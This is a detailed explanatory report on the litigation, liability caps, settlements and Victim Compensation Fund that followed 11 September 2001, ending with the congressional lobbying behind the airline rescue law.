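These claims total $26.2 billion, although Barry and Kwarta also describe the total as approaching $30 billion in one place and exceeding it in another. Nearly all of the total concerned New York. If each aircraft carried the assumed $1.5 billion of cover, the two that hit the towers had $3 billion between them, or about 11 cents for each dollar claimed. Twice as much insurance would still have covered less than a quarter of the claims.

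The death claims look small only because most families took money from the Victim Compensation Fund and gave up the right to sue. The families who sued asked for an average of just over $10 million for each death. If the families of all 2,977 people killed had asked for the same average, the death claims would have been about $31 billion, more than all the property claims. That estimate is probably too high, because families with the largest losses had the most to gain from suing. It still shows that the fund protected the airlines' insurance as well as compensating victims.

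The cap's effect on an airline depends on how much a court would have awarded. Suppose an airline has $1.5 billion of insurance and another $3 billion of its own assets that claimants could reach.

| Damages awarded | Paid with the cap | Paid without the cap | Cost of the cap to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 13.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

If damages are $1 billion, the cap changes nothing. If they are $13 billion, the cap saves the airline, but claimants would not have recovered most of their damages even without it. The cap is hardest to defend when damages are $4 billion, because without it this airline could have paid every claimant in full and stayed solvent.

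### The ruling on people on the ground

The airlines accepted that they owed a duty of care to their passengers and crew, but denied owing one to office workers in the towers.

On 9 September 2003, Judge Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused the airlines' request to dismiss the ground victims' claims (*In Re September 11 Litigation*, 2003). About seventy injured people and representatives of the dead had sued by then, along with ten organisations that had lost property. The airlines had made their request before either side gathered evidence, so he had to assume that all the claimants' allegations were true. He was deciding whether they had a case to argue, and he stressed that he was not judging how the airlines had behaved.

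New York courts weigh five considerations when they decide whether a duty exists:

- **What people reasonably expect.** Hellerstein thought that airlines and the public both understood airport screening to protect people on the ground as well as passengers.
- **Whether claims could multiply without end.** There were many victims, but they were an identifiable group who had suffered injury or property damage.
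- **Whether liability could be unlimited.** The claimants still had to prove negligence, and Congress had capped the total.
- **Who could best prevent the harm.** The airlines and their security firms controlled who and what went on board, and the checks that protected passengers would protect everyone else.
- **Whether the ruling would create a new kind of liability.** Courts had already held airlines responsible when badly flown or badly maintained aircraft hit houses and cars.

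The third answer probably frustrated the airlines. Their lawyer had warned of unlimited liability to an indeterminate group, and the judge replied that section 408 had already removed much of that danger. The cap, which was meant to protect the airlines, thus made it easier for a court to let the lawsuits against them continue.

The airlines also argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks, because terrorists had never before deliberately flown a hijacked airliner into a building. Hellerstein answered that a company doesn't have to foresee exactly how the harm will happen, as long as it is the kind of danger the duty exists to prevent. Screening exists to stop hijackings, and an airline could foresee that a hijacked aircraft might crash and kill people on the ground.

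He illustrated the limit of this reasoning with a case about a petrol station. Its attendants had let a customer leave his engine running while he filled up, and the car rolled backwards and hit someone. The station was not liable, because the rule against leaving engines running exists to prevent fires, and a rolling car is a different danger.

Courts had earlier rejected claims against the companies that made and sold the ammonium nitrate fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the later Oklahoma City bombing. New York's highest court had also refused to hold gun makers responsible for careless marketing that put guns in criminals' hands. Hellerstein distinguished these cases because the airlines controlled who boarded each flight, while the fertiliser makers could not control who bought their product or turned it into a bomb, and a gun passed through many hands between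 the factory and the crime.

The same test did not excuse Boeing or the Trade Center's owners. Boeing could have foreseen hijackers forcing their way through a weak cockpit door, and the owners could have foreseen a large fire, whoever started it. The claimants later dropped their case against the Trade Center's leaseholders, who stayed in the litigation only to pursue their own claims.

FindLaw's *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* called this reasoning superficial and argued that New York law gave good reason to dismiss the ground victims' claims at once. The criticism has some merit, because New York courts had been reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, and none of the plane crashes Hellerstein used as examples was deliberate. But dismissing those claims would have had the strange result that a passenger's family could sue over a careless checkpoint search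 while the family of someone killed on the ground by the same plane could not.

Later rulings limited the duty. The leaseholders blamed American for the second crash as well as the first, partly because it had waited 21 minutes before telling the authorities that Flight 11 had been hijacked. Hellerstein held in *In re September 11 litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009) that American had no duty to the victims of a United flight, since it had neither screened nor carried that flight's passengers. FindLaw's *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation* agreed that a second hijacking on the same morning would have seemed very remote to American's managers. It also found some irony in the result, because Hellerstein had given little weight in 2003 to how surprising the attacks were.

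United won a similar ruling in 2012. Debris from the North Tower had destroyed a nearby building, 7 World Trade Center, and its leaseholder wanted United to pay, although an American Airlines plane had hit the tower. The leaseholder based its claim on the airport in Portland, Maine, where two of the hijackers had passed through security that morning before connecting to Flight 11 in Boston. United shared some residual responsibility for the Portland checkpoint, but Hellerstein found this connection too weak. He cited the danger of "potentially limitless liability" in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*. Nine years earlier, the cap had helped him to discount that danger.

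These rulings mattered because of the cap. Barry and Kwarta explain that claimants sued more than thirty companies to reach more insurance. When the court removed an airline from a claim, none of that airline's policy could be used to pay it.

### What happened to the families' cases

The families' lawyers spent years gathering evidence, and the two sides took more than a hundred depositions (interviews under oath) about who was at fault. Almost all the death cases had settled by 2010. Barry and Kwarta do not report what the families received.

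By 2011 only one death case was left. Mary Bavis was suing United over the death of her son Mark, a passenger on Flight 175, and her trial was due that autumn. She wanted the jury to decide whether United had taken reasonable care, the ordinary test under state law. United argued that federal law alone set the standard for aviation security, so a company that had followed the FAA's rules could not be negligent.

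Hellerstein agreed that a single federal standard applied, because Congress had wanted uniform rules for screening passengers. He did not decide whether United had met that standard, but Bavis could no longer win just by persuading a jury that a sensible airline would have done more than the government required. She settled twelve days later.

### How the property claims ended

The largest settlement came from the property cases. In December 2009, after mediation by a retired federal judge, the claimants in 18 of the 21 cases agreed to accept $1.2 billion for claims of $4.4 billion, or about 27 cents on the dollar. The true discount was larger, because New York law adds interest at 9% a year to an award, which would have added more than $3 billion by then. The court attributed the low amount to the difficulty of proving both fault and damages.

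The insurers of Flight 11 paid 48% of the money, and the insurers of Globe, its screening firm, paid 12%. The insurers of United Flight 175 and its screening firm, Huntleigh, together paid the other 40%. The split roughly followed the damage each flight had caused, but it also reflected how much insurance each company had left.

The Trade Center's leaseholders, companies connected with the property developer Larry Silverstein, had not joined the settlement and objected to it. They argued that the cap had turned the insurance into a limited fund for all the victims, so the court should work out everyone's fair share before anyone was paid. Otherwise, they said, the first to settle could leave too little for the rest.

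The courts disagreed, and an appeals court upheld the settlement in 2011 (Clifford Law Offices, *Second Circuit Affirms $1.2 Billion 9/11 Property Damage Settlement*). The cap was meant to protect the defendants and did not create a fund for claimants, so New York's ordinary rule of first come, first served applied and the whole $1.2 billion counted towards the cap. The law professor Sebok had predicted this problem in *Assessing the New Airline Law* (2001), two days after the Act became law, and advised anyone planning to sue to do so quickly.

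Three claimants had not settled. One was Cantor Fitzgerald, a bond dealer that had offices at the top of the North Tower and lost 658 employees. It first valued its claim against American at about $100 million and raised it to nearly $1 billion in 2009. Hellerstein ruled in 2011 that a company can't recover damages for the deaths of its staff, because that right belongs to their families. Cantor and American then settled before trial.

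Another plaintiff, the owner of a nearby building, sued to recover the cost of removing toxic dust. It had missed the deadline for suing under the Stabilization Act, so it used a federal pollution law. That law excuses companies when an act of war is the only cause of the pollution. The courts held that the attacks were an act of war under that law, though Hellerstein said his ruling should not affect the negligence cases or the meaning of insurance policies.

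### The Trade Center leaseholders' claim

That left the Silverstein companies, which had the largest claim. They had agreed in April 2001 to pay $2.8 billion for 99-year leases on the Trade Center. Their insurance covered $3.5 billion for each "occurrence", so they argued that the two aircraft counted as two occurrences. After years of litigation, they won that argument against some insurers, lost it against others, and collected $4.1 billion. They wanted another $13.7 billion from the airlines and the other aviation defendants.

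Much of the difference was the cost of rebuilding. But in New York, the owner of destroyed property can recover its lost value or its replacement cost, whichever is less. Hellerstein decided that the leases had been worth no more than the $2.8 billion the companies had just agreed to pay for them. New York law also reduces damages by any insurance money paid for the same loss, so the airlines would owe nothing if the $4.1 billion had paid for that loss.

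In July 2013, Judge Hellerstein held a five-day trial, without a jury, on whether the insurance had paid for the same loss. He decided that it had and dismissed the case. He also dismissed the claim over 7 World Trade Center. The leaseholder's own expert had put that building's value before the attacks at no more than $737 million, and its insurance had paid $831 million.

In September 2015 the appeals court agreed with most of this by two votes to one. But it held that Hellerstein had valued the buildings when he should have valued the leases. A lease is worth what somebody would pay to take it over, along with the duty to pay the rent. If the rent was as high as the property justified, the lease might have been worth nothing. The court also told him to consider whether the leases had a negative value after the attacks, which would have increased the loss.

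In April 2017 Hellerstein again put the value before the attacks at about $2.8 billion and thought a negative value afterwards unlikely. The airlines now expected to win, but they had to win every remaining point and then win again on appeal, and losing any one point would give the leaseholders a jury trial on the whole case. The leaseholders settled on 21 December 2017 for about $95 million, less than 1% of their claim.

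Ordinary New York rules about damages, not the cap, did most to defeat the $13.7 billion claim. The defendants who paid in 2017 still had room under their caps, since the court counted the $95 million towards those limits. The cap had therefore not yet blocked any payment by those companies, though it may have led earlier claimants to accept less.

### Did the cap let the airlines off?

Sebok called section 408 a radical change to the law because, even if the airlines were partly to blame, their insurers would pay everything and they would pay nothing themselves. He pointed out that earlier caps on damages had at least some relation to the victim's injury, while this one depended on whatever insurance an airline happened to have bought.

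Section 408 might have weakened deterrence by leading companies to expect similar protection after a future attack, though it could not have made anyone careless before 11 September, because Congress wrote it afterwards. When a cap is set at the level of a company's insurance, a company that buys less insurance also gets a lower cap. If airlines came to rely on such caps, they would have a reason to buy less cover, unless the law required a minimum. New York City's cap addressed this problem by setting a floor of $350 million.

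Defenders of the cap can reply that a verdict for the full amount of the claims would have bankrupted the airlines, leaving victims to compete with other creditors for what was left. Lewinsohn adds that uncertainty about liability had almost closed the credit markets to the airlines. On this view, without the cap the airlines might have failed before any victim won a case.

That argument was reasonable in September 2001, when nobody knew which claims would survive, but it looks weaker with hindsight. The 18 settled property cases involved claims of $4.4 billion, the death cases about $1 billion and Cantor's case nearly $1 billion. The total is a little over $6 billion before interest, against two airlines and the other defendants, many of which had their own insurance. If a jury had awarded all of it, the airlines might have been in the middle row of the table above, where a company can pay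 its victims and the cap protects its shareholders instead. But that depends on the fund having already removed most of the death claims.

Sebok doubted that the airlines would have lost. New York did not hold airlines strictly liable for damage on the ground, so claimants had to prove negligence, and then prove that it had caused the towers to collapse as well as burn. He still thought Congress was right to act, because he didn't want the victims' compensation to depend on whether the airlines were at fault. If they were not, the victims would get nothing, and if they were, the government could refuse to help. His argument supports the fund more than the cap, because Congress could have paid the victims without limiting what the airlines owed.

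The other complaint is that the public never learned in court what the airlines had done wrong. Many families who sued told reporters they wanted to prove the airlines could have done more, according to FindLaw's commentary on the 2003 ruling. They didn't get a verdict, and some of the record stayed closed. Hellerstein refused to let the airlines question FBI agents, citing delay and national security. He sealed the terms of the $1.2 billion settlement and released the total only after the New York Times intervened. The amount each claimant received stayed secret.

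The cap was probably a small part of the reason. The airlines still had to give evidence, and the cap did not prevent a trial. The fund removed far more cases, and settlements ended nearly all the rest. Barry and Kwarta write that after 2010 the defence deliberately fought over the size of the damages and used its victories to settle, so that no jury would hear evidence about fault. Companies without a cap use the same tactic. Without the cap, a larger possible award would have given claimants more reason to hold out for a trial, but it would also have given the airlines more reason to settle.

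## The Victim Compensation Fund

The Stabilization Act offered victims of 11 September money from the government if they gave up their right to sue. From 2001 to 2004, the Victim Compensation Fund awarded $7.05 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured survivors. Congress later reopened the fund for people the attacks had made ill, and by August 2026 it had awarded them another $18.56 billion. Together, these awards are more than five times the cash the government gave the airlines.

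### The bargain

Anyone who submitted a claim gave up the right to sue over the crashes in any federal or state court. The U.S. Congress made one exception, for suits to collect other money owed for the same loss, such as a life insurance benefit that the insurer refused to pay. People who had already sued could submit a claim only if they dropped their cases within 90 days after the government issued the fund's rules.

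A special master appointed by the Attorney General decided every claim. He could not consider negligence or any other kind of fault, so a family did not have to show that an airline had done anything wrong. He could not award punitive damages. He had 120 days to decide a claim and another 20 to authorise payment, and nobody could appeal his decision to a court. Congress set no limit on individual awards or on the total, and committed the government in advance to pay whatever he awarded.

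The fund covered people on the four flights, other than the hijackers, and people who suffered physical harm at the crash sites during the attacks or in the immediate aftermath. Foreigners and undocumented immigrants were eligible, although some undocumented families feared that a claim would lead to deportation. The families of 11 undocumented victims eventually received awards.

The bargain also protected the airlines' insurance, as the small number of death claims in court suggested. If each of the four aircraft carried $1.5 billion of cover, the round figure assumed earlier, the total was $6 billion, almost exactly what the fund paid bereaved families. If the families had won the same amounts in court, they would have used up nearly all the insurance, leaving little for claims over destroyed buildings.

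The cap in turn made the fund more attractive. A family that sued might wait for years and then find that other claimants had used up the insurance money, while the fund offered a payment within months.

### How Feinberg calculated an award

The Attorney General appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg as special master on 26 November 2001. Less than four weeks later, he and the Department of Justice issued interim rules and opened the fund. They received 2,687 comments on those rules and issued the final version in March 2002.

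Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, explain that the Act pulled him in two directions. He had to consider each claimant's individual circumstances, but he also had to decide thousands of claims quickly and consistently. He therefore published a standard calculation, which gave each bereaved family a "presumed" award. The family could accept the result or ask for a hearing to argue that its case was unusual. The calculation was:

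award = economic loss + $250,000 for the victim's suffering + $100,000 each for the spouse and every dependant − collateral sources

Economic loss means the money that the family would have received from the victim's future earnings. To estimate it, the fund:

1. took the victim's yearly income, usually averaged over 1998 to 2001, but counted no more than $231,000, a level that only 2% of Americans exceeded;
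2. added employer benefits such as health insurance, and subtracted income tax;
3. subtracted what the victim would have spent on himself or herself, since the family had not lost that money;
4. assumed that pay would rise by 3% a year, plus an extra amount that depended on age, until the end of an average working life;
5. subtracted 3% for the risk of unemployment;
6. converted the total to its present value, the smaller sum that would grow into those future payments if the family invested it now.

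Many of the assumptions favoured claimants. Men on average work more years than women and get larger pay rises, so the fund used the men's figures for everyone. It also kept each victim's tax rate fixed while assuming that their pay would grow. Children and students had no earnings to project, so the fund generally used the average American wage of $32,864. For homemakers and retired people, it estimated what the family would have to pay someone else to do the victim's work at home.

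Feinberg chose equal sums for suffering because he could not justify ranking one death above another. Some victims had been hostages for many minutes, others had died within seconds, and in most cases nobody knew exactly what had happened. The $250,000 roughly matched what federal programmes paid the families of soldiers and public safety officers killed on duty. He increased the fixed sums in only 75 death claims, for example when someone had died of burns days or months after the attacks, or when a child had lost both parents.

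Feinberg then subtracted collateral sources, the other payments a family received for the same loss. Congress had listed life insurance, pensions, death benefits and government payments, but had not defined them closely. This allowed him to choose not to deduct a victim's own retirement savings, gifts from charities, or future payments that might stop, such as a pension that a widow would lose if she remarried. He also credited families with the premiums they had paid for life insurance. The deductions still reduced awards by 29% and saved the government $2.9 billion.

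### Two worked examples

Two hypothetical victims were both 40, married with two children and expecting to work for another 22 years. One earned $400,000 a year and had $2 million of life insurance. The other earned $25,000 a year and had no life insurance. This simplified example assumes that neither had employer benefits, that both spent a fifth of their after-tax income on themselves, and that pay growth and the conversion to present value cancel out. The tax rates are also assumptions.

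| | High earner | Low earner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $400,000 | $25,000 |
| Income that the fund counted | $231,000 | $25,000 |
| After tax at 30% and 10% | $161,700 | $22,500 |
| After the victim's own spending | $129,360 | $18,000 |
| After 3% for unemployment | $125,479 | $17,460 |
| Economic loss over 22 years | $2,761,000 | $384,000 |
| Plus fixed sums | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Minus life insurance | $2,000,000 | $0 |
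| **Award** | **$1,311,000** | **$934,000** |

The high earner made 16 times as much as the low earner, but the high earner's family gets an award only 40% larger. The income ceiling and the fixed sums explain part of this, and the life insurance explains most of the rest. With the insurance included, the high earner's family has $3.3 million, about three and a half times as much as the low earner's family.

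The calculation would have produced an award of $111,000 for the high earner's family, which had $3.2 million of life insurance. If the high earner had never bought the insurance, the fund would have paid the whole $3.3 million, so the policy left the family no better off, apart from the credit for premiums. In practice, Feinberg gave every bereaved family at least $250,000, even when its collateral sources were larger than its calculated loss.

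Families of victims who had earned more than $231,000 a year could ask the special master to count income above that ceiling. He often agreed if the victim had earned that much consistently, but one year of high earnings was not enough. When he agreed, he used less generous assumptions about tax and the victim's own spending, and he treated bonuses as less certain than salary.

### Who took part and what they received

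The families of 97% of the dead took part, accounting for 2,880 of 2,973 possible death claims, according to the legal news service JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004). Feinberg's *Closing Statement from the Special Master* counted more than 7,300 death and injury claims processed by June 2004. The fund paid 5,560 of them. Most of the unpaid claims were presumably for injuries, because almost every bereaved family received an award.

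Feinberg and colleagues report $6.0 billion in awards for deaths, an average of $2.08 million, and $1.05 billion for injuries, an average of just under $400,000. Death awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. JURIST gives a top figure of over $8 million, perhaps because it included the injured. Dividing the money paid to each income group by its number of claims gives these averages:

| Victim's yearly income | Death claims | Average award |
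|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 180 | $1.07 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.52 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.30 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.39 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.75 million |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | 52 | $5.67 million |
| $2 million and over | 25 | $6.28 million |

Over 60% of the victims had earned less than $100,000, and their families received about $1.5 million on average. The typical award was probably well below the overall average of $2.08 million, because a small number of large awards raised that average.

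The top group had earned at least 80 times as much as the bottom group, but its average award was only about six times as large. Those top awards must often have been based on income above the $231,000 ceiling. Twenty-two years at that income comes to $5.1 million before any tax or deduction, and the highest earners' families received more than that on average after deductions.

Awards for men averaged $2.28 million and awards for women $1.44 million. Using the men's tables for everyone did not close this gap, because the calculation still started from each person's past earnings. Differences in age and number of dependants may also have contributed.

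Feinberg called the fund an unqualified success, mainly because so many families had joined. He gave five reasons they joined: lawsuits were slow and uncertain, families could find out in advance roughly what they would get, his staff helped them build their claims, they could tell their story at a hearing, and they could bring the matter to an end. His staff did track down evidence that would increase families' awards, and he and his senior lawyers held hundreds of meetings with claimants. But we can't tell from the participation rate how far families joined because the fund was good and how far because suing was a poor alternative, which Congress had made worse by capping the airlines' liability.

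### Where the rest of the money came from

The fund was only one source of money after the attacks. *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks* (2004), a study by the non-profit research institute RAND, examined four: insurance, government programmes, charity and tort law, under which victims can sue for harm. Its researchers, Lloyd Dixon and Rachel Kaganoff Stern, combined figures from published reports, academic articles and the press with structured interviews in New York. They included the dead and seriously injured at all three crash sites, but businesses, workers and residents only in New York City.

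They found $38.1 billion in payments:

- insurers paid $19.6 billion, or 51%;
- government programmes paid $15.8 billion, or 42%;
- charities paid $2.7 billion, or 7%;
- lawsuits had so far paid nothing.

RAND calls this a rough estimate because some benefits were impossible to measure. The estimate also leaves out aid to airlines and repairs to public buildings and transport. Lawsuits later led to payments, but the $1.2 billion property settlement of 2009 equals only about 3% of RAND's total.

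Businesses received $23.3 billion, or 61% of the money, mostly from their own insurance. Another $10.6 billion was compensation for deaths and serious injuries. Payments averaged $3.1 million for each civilian killed or seriously injured, with 69% coming from the fund, 23% from insurance and 8% from charity.

RAND also asked whether the fund had made up for what families lost, but couldn't give a firm answer on lost income. Feinberg had been generous in not deducting charity, but he paid nothing for the loss of a parent's guidance, and some of his assumptions probably underestimated lifetime earnings. The evidence on suffering is clearer. The fund's fixed sums were much lower than jury awards in a sample of plane crash cases from the mid-1990s. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the many cases that settle tend to produce smaller payments and judges sometimes reduce verdicts. Still,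 a family with a strong case against an uncapped airline might have done better in court.

### The dispute over fairness

The loudest complaint was that the fund valued some lives more than others. Families of lower earners found it insulting that the fund paid more for a banker's death than for a waiter's. Families of the highest earners also objected, because they thought the income ceiling left them with less than the Act had promised.

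Some families sued Feinberg and the government in January 2003. They argued that he had imposed an unlawful cap on awards, and that he should not have considered what a family needed or already owned. Judge Hellerstein dismissed the case that May, and an appeals court agreed in September. The appeals court said a hidden cap would have been illegal, but it found Feinberg had not imposed one. So claimants could ask a court whether his rules followed the Act, but no court could review the amount of an individual award.

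When people complained that awards were unequal, Feinberg first replied that Congress had left him no choice, because the Act required him to consider economic loss and individual circumstances. He had tried to narrow the gaps where he could. By the end he doubted the design itself. JURIST reports that he told an interviewer it might have been better "to provide the same amount for all eligible claimants". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success*, he also thought equal payments might have caused less controversy.

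Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, argued that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. The figures above support him. If Feinberg had divided the same $6 billion equally, each family would have received $2.08 million. For the families of the 476 victims who had earned $200,000 or more, that would have been less than the average award in their income group, in most cases far less, and these families had the most to gain from suing. If even half of them had gone to court, the airlines would have faced well over a hundred more death cases, each with a large claim for lost income. Awards had to be unequal partly to keep these families from making claims on the airlines' insurance.

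Families of emergency responders were especially unhappy with the formula. The fund paid an average of $1.64 million for a fire department employee and $2.46 million for someone in finance, banking, insurance or accounting. But those figures leave out the survivor pensions that Feinberg had deducted from the firefighters' awards and the money their families received from charities. RAND found that responders made up 14% of the dead and seriously injured and received 18% of the benefits from all sources. That is roughly $4.2 million each, compared with $3.1 million for civilians. The firefighters' families therefore received smaller awards but probably more money overall.

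Other families thought it unfair to deduct life insurance, since this penalised people who had planned ahead. They pointed out that courts don't usually make this deduction when a family sues over a death. Feinberg answered that the Act required it, and that he had a duty to taxpayers as well as to families. The deduction makes sense if the fund was meant to meet families' needs, since a family with $2 million of insurance needs less help. It makes less sense if the fund was paying families to give up their right to sue, because a family with insurance gave up the same right and got less for it.

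Some of the people RAND interviewed pointed out that earlier victims of terrorism in the United States and victims of other crimes had received nothing comparable. Families of soldiers killed in action received far less. Other interviewees wanted more of the money to go to small businesses and workers who had lost their jobs.

Congress created the fund in a law to save the airlines, which is a likelier explanation than compassion for why the families of people killed in the Oklahoma City bombing had no similar fund. The families of people killed on 11 September had plausible claims against an industry that Congress wanted to keep in business. The Oklahoma City families had no such claim, since the courts had rejected lawsuits against the fertiliser makers. Feinberg's report describes the fund as unique and as an expression of compassion by American taxpayers. Compassion may explain the public's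 support, but the Oklahoma City families deserved compassion too.

The last major objection was that the government had pressed grieving people to sign away their right to sue. They had two years to decide, and some needed money sooner. To make sure families knew what they were choosing, Feinberg let them meet his staff and get a realistic estimate of their award before they committed. Under his rules, a claim counted as filed only when the fund judged it "substantially complete", so a family could ask questions and hand over documents without losing its right to sue. Families in financial hardship could get $50,000 at once after proving they were eligible.

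These were good protections against an uninformed choice, but they don't address the deeper complaint that Congress had limited what families could win in court and then offered them money not to sue. Feinberg could not have changed that. He also could not give families who wanted it a public finding about what the airlines had done wrong, because the Act did not let him consider fault.

### The reopening for illness

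The original fund closed in 2004, but many people who had breathed the dust at the World Trade Center became ill later. Breathing problems already made up 51% of the original fund's injury claims. On 2 January 2011, President Barack Obama signed a law to reopen the fund, according to the Federal Register's *James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act of 2010* (2011), and it resumed work that October.

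Congress at first treated the reopened fund as temporary. In December 2015 it voted to extend the fund for another five years, according to the public radio station WSHU's *9/11 Victim Compensation Fund Triples Payments In Past Year* (2016). In July 2019 it moved the claims deadline from December 2020 to 1 October 2090 and agreed to provide whatever money eligible claims required. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* confirms that the total has no cap.

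The reopened fund had received 112,302 claims and awarded $18.56 billion by 31 August 2026, according to its *VCF Program Statistics* (2026). The awards total more than two and a half times what the first fund paid. The reopened fund awarded $1.52 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $1.84 billion in all of 2025.

Individual awards are much smaller than under the original fund. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports awards to over 71,000 people by the end of 2025, which works out at a little under $240,000 each. The reopened fund costs more because it covers many more people. Its current special master, Allison Turkel, writes that illnesses linked to the attacks have now killed far more people than died on the day.

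Claimants also wait longer. In August 2026 the fund was deciding claims from before May 2025, a wait of about 16 months or more, whereas the 2001 Act gave Feinberg 120 days to decide a claim. New claims averaged 700 a month in 2024, 900 in 2025 and about 790 in the first eight months of 2026. The fund estimates that more than 400,000 people were exposed to toxins in New York alone. The 112,302 claims so far are equal to little more than a quarter of that number, though many of those exposed will never become ill or file a claim.

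Some of the first fund's claimants are still disputing the bargain. In 2015 Congress created a separate fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, but limited what it would pay people who had already received money from the Victim Compensation Fund. Edgeworth Economics' *Compensation for 9/11 Victims and Their Families*, which argues for more compensation, says the limits effectively shut out many widows, widowers and children. When they accepted their awards, they could not have known that doing so would limit their payments from a later fund.

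## Airline lobbying, and who paid for airport security

In September 2001 the airlines asked Congress for money, insurance and protection from lawsuits, and got most of it within eleven days of the attacks. They also asked the government to take over airport security. Congress agreed to that two months later, and the airlines then spent years disputing their share of the cost.

### The session of 14 September

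Don Young of Alaska, the Republican chairman of the House transportation committee, brought the first rescue bill to the floor late on Friday 14 September with James Oberstar, the committee's senior Democrat. It offered $2.5 billion in cash for losses that airlines could document, and $12.5 billion in loans and loan guarantees. No committee had held a hearing on the bill, so Young needed unanimous consent for the House to consider it.

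*Preserving Viability of United States Air Transportation System* (2001), the transcript in the Congressional Record, shows that members knew little about the bill they were being asked to pass. John LaFalce of New York first heard of the $15 billion total at about 4:30 that afternoon, then found a four o'clock newspaper story that gave the figure as $4 billion. David Obey of Wisconsin asked whether the White House supported the bill. Young said that officials had attended the meeting and raised no objection, but Obey's staff had heard otherwise. Young also warned that airline shares would crash on Monday and bring down the wider market, and he told doubters to "ride your horses, paddle your canoes". Obey asked for "fewer threats and more information".

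Paul Kanjorski of Pennsylvania suggested a resolution promising help to any industry the attacks had damaged. Oberstar replied that airlines couldn't take a resolution to the bank. At about 12:20 a.m. Lloyd Doggett of Texas objected, which stopped the aid from passing that night. He said he might well vote for it after a proper hearing, but that passing it at midnight would encourage others to line up at the Treasury door.

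The bill's supporters seem to have known that the Senate had already left until the following week, although Lewinsohn writes that they overlooked this. In the transcript, Young himself said the Senate would not act in time. He and his allies wanted a House vote to reassure investors before the stock market opened.

Doggett's objection gave everyone a week to bargain. The table compares the failed bill, the airlines' requests as listed by the Eno Center for Transportation (2001), and the final law.

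| | Failed bill | Airlines' requests | Stabilization Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Loans or guarantees | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes | Possible delay in payments | Relief worth $7.8 billion | Short delay in payments |
| Lawsuits over 11 September | Nothing | Protection from claims on the ground | Liability cap and Victim Compensation Fund |
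| War-risk insurance | Nothing | Federal help | Federal cover and refunds |
| Airport security | Nothing | Federal takeover | Left for a later law |

The delay helped the airlines more than it hurt them. The final bill gave them twice as much cash as the failed first bill and added protection from lawsuits. Taxpayers gained something too, because Senators Peter Fitzgerald of Illinois and Jon Corzine of New Jersey got a provision for warrants into the final bill, which the first bill had lacked.

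### The bargain over money and lawsuits

Starting that Monday, airline representatives lobbied members across Congress, telling them that airlines would begin filing for bankruptcy unless they got cash and credit by 27 September. The White House had stayed out of the first bill, but it now led the talks, and negotiators settled the outline of a deal at a meeting on 20 September.

Leo Mullin, the head of Delta Air Lines, spoke for the industry at the hearings. He reached $5 billion of losses for September alone by adding:

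- $1.36 billion for four days without flights, at $340 million of spending a day;
- $3.36 billion for the rest of the month, on the assumption that airlines would lose 60% of their expected revenue;
- $300 million for cargo airlines and others outside the trade association.

Lewinsohn shows that the first two figures were too high. The airlines did not bear all their usual costs during the four-day closure, because grounded aircraft burn no fuel, and he puts the loss for those days at $974 million. Mullin's second figure implied normal revenue of $350 million a day, but Wall Street analysts put it at $250 million to $275 million. Mullin counted only 60% of the revenue as lost, so this error added between $0.7 billion and $1 billion to his total, not the $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion that Lewinsohn gives. With both corrections, September's losses come to a little under $4 billion.

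The airlines dropped their request to suspend ticket and fuel taxes after airports and construction firms, which wanted the revenue for building projects, quietly lobbied against it.

The hardest bargaining was over lawsuits. Lenders wanted a limit on what the airlines could owe, but a cap alone would have helped the airlines at the expense of bereaved families. Senator Charles Schumer of New York described "a huge fight on the liability issue" in the published congressional debate. He had objected that families of people killed in the towers would be treated worse than earlier victims on the ground, and said the new fund had fixed this.

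Senator John McCain defended combining the liability cap with the fund because it would keep the airlines in business and compensate victims regardless of how the courts ruled on fault. The negotiators added the fund late in the week and rejected proposals to limit its total cost, which dismayed several leading Republicans. In effect, Congress won support for the cap by promising an open-ended amount of public money, and the airlines paid nothing towards the fund.

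The Act also benefited members of Congress from places with few flights. It authorised $120 million for air service to small communities and let the Secretary of Transportation require airlines that took aid to keep serving the places they had served before the attacks.

On 21 September the Senate passed the bill by 96 votes to 1 and the House by 356 to 54, according to the Associated Press' *Congress approves $15 billion to compensate airlines for terror-related losses* (2001). The only vote against it in the Senate came from Fitzgerald, whose state had hubs for both United and American. He calculated that Delta had lost about $210 million while the government grounded its aircraft and would receive about $800 million in cash. He saw this as moving the loss from the airlines' shareholders to taxpayers.

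### Why workers and other industries waited

Airlines were laying off about 100,000 people, and the Act gave those workers nothing. Martin Frost, a Texas Democrat, told the House that his party thought it had an agreement to extend the workers' unemployment pay and health cover, but that the agreement "was lost at some point late last night" (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2926*, 2001). Transport unions had lobbied for airline aid earlier that week but turned against the bill when they saw that it left out their members.

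The House allowed one hour of debate and one attempt to change the bill. Peter DeFazio of Oregon used that attempt to propose that airlines pay for 18 months of health insurance for laid-off staff, and that federal employees screen passengers. The proposal failed by 174 votes to 239. Every Republican who voted opposed it, and all but 30 Democrats supported it. The leaders of both parties promised to return to the workers' needs soon, but Congress did not pass extra unemployment benefits specifically for these workers until April 2003.

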